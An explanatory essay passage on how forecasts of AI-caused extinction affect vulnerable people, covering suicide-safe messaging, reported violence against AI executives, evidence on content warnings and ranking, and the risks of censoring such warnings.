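> I work on AI safety, and I think there's a 40 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. That's my own judgement, and many researchers put the chance much lower. No company knows how to control what it's building. I think a treaty could cut the risk a lot, so I'm spending this year campaigning for one. When I first came to believe this, I could hardly sleep. Talking to my sister helped. I'm still worried, but I sleep and I see my friends. If this frightens you, I hope you'll talk to someone you trust. If you're thinking about suicide, you can call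 or text 988 in the US, and other countries have similar lines.

The two sentences that state the danger are unchanged in the rewritten post. The rewrite omits "It's over" and "None of us will grow old" because they contradict the writer's own estimate, so it is more accurate as well as less bleak.

It is also more than twice as long, which is a disadvantage where short posts spread best. Everything the researcher adds has to be true, so a researcher who saw no hope in a treaty would have to leave out the sentence about campaigning.

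### When hopelessness leads to violence

*Death and Desperation* is a forum post prompted by Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk of dying with dignity, which the writer worried was making some vulnerable members feel desperate. The forum's culture encouraged people to "do something", and many had responded by taking up safety research. But the writer argued that once people think their families are in danger, the same phrase "becomes a war cry", and attacking a data centre might look like the only hope left, especially to someone lonely and depressed who dreams of saving humanity. Early voters downvoted the post. One reader upvoted it, reasoning that volatile people need something productive to do. Commenters then discussed supporting such members or giving them ways to help others, but nobody had a definite plan.

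In the best-documented case of violence, in April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate alight, and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to a federal complaint reported by Fortune (2026), he had written about AI's danger to humanity and about extinction. The authorities say he planned the attack and meant to kill Altman. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his lawyers say he was having "an acute mental health crisis" and call the case "a property crime at best". He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

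Both accounts of his state of mind could be true, since a person in crisis may fixate on a fear that millions of other people have without hurting anyone. Neither account shows whether he would have attacked someone if he had never read a grim forecast, or whether he acted from despair or from anger.

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that threats against AI companies are rising, but the motives vary. One man who had applied for a job at Anthropic allegedly threatened employees' children over something he accused the company of stealing. Another slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. That incident ended without violence or an arrest. The number of threats therefore doesn't show how many people grim forecasts have driven to despair. The companies'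 own publicity may also contribute. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

Nobody knows how many people have harmed themselves out of fear of AI. Death records don't list a person's fears about the future. WHO stresses that suicide never has a single cause, so a headline blaming a death on AI forecasts would be too simple, even if the person had talked about little else.

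WHO cites some evidence that sensational reports of killings lead others to copy them, though there is less research on this than on copycat suicides. Reporters who cover attacks on AI companies can leave out the attacker's name where it adds nothing, decline to quote manifestos, and never reveal where AI staff live. Forecasters should also say that violence by individuals is wrong and would not stop AI, since other companies would carry on, and they should name something lawful that might help. Careless quotation can undermine that message. For example, Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforcing an international halt carry out air strikes on rogue data centres, and a clip that omits the governments could sound like a call for anyone to attack them.

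### Warnings, age limits and ranking

The evidence that content warnings help is poor. In 2023 the psychologist Victoria Bridgland and colleagues combined the results of experiments on trigger warnings and found that the warnings did not make distressing material less upsetting, but did make people more anxious beforehand. The warnings also did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

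These experiments were not about AI, but there is little reason to expect content warnings to work better for AI forecasts. A warning like "This post discusses human extinction" already reveals the most frightening part. Filters are more promising because they let people decide in advance what to avoid. A forum can let members hide every post about AI catastrophe, so someone going through a bad month can keep reading about other things.

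Age limits are less precise. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, and British law requires platforms to keep children away from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The British approach suits the worst material, such as a post telling despairing readers to end their lives. Extending it to every grim forecast would block a 15-year-old from news that adults around her are discussing, and she would probably hear it at school anyway, without the caveats.

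Ranking deserves more attention, because software that chooses posts by clicks tends to favour bad news. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 versions of headlines from the website Upworthy and found that each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. A teenager who lingers over one video about extinction may then get dozens more. The danger of this repetition is clearest for self-harm content. In 2022 a London coroner found that a 14-year-old girl's death had been contributed to by online material, some of which platforms had supplied without her asking for it.

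Platforms could limit how many similar posts they recommend to one person in an evening without removing any, so anyone who wanted more warnings could still search for them. Writers who add something about coping may not lose readers, since WHO cites some evidence that people often share helpful posts about suicide more than sensational ones.

### The charge of censorship

People who think AI may kill everyone have good reason to distrust rules about how they may say so. Journalists in several countries have also resisted guidelines for reporting on suicide, arguing that the evidence doesn't justify changing how they report. But Scotti Requena and colleagues note that most of those guidelines are voluntary, although some professional bodies have added them to their codes of practice. AI researchers can likewise choose to add a helpline number and remove phrases like "It's over" without censoring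 anyone.

Compulsory messaging rules can backfire. In 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a forum post that some readers had found deeply distressing, about a future AI that might punish people who had not helped to create it. He then banned discussion of the idea for years. The ban made the idea famous, and far more people came across it than had read the original post.

Having platforms enforce such rules poses a more serious danger. Meta and Google run enormous platforms and also build advanced AI. If they could bury any post they judged harmful to mental health, they would decide how many people hear that their own products may be dangerous. The same power would tempt a government that found the warnings inconvenient.

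Any compulsory rule should therefore be narrow. It can cover encouragement of suicide or violence, whatever the subject, and it can limit how often software recommends similar material to people who haven't asked for it. It should not depend on how likely the writer thinks disaster is or whether the writer wants AI development to stop. Platforms should also publish how they apply the rule, so outsiders can check whether a post saying AI will probably kill everyone reaches as many people as an equally popular one saying it won't.
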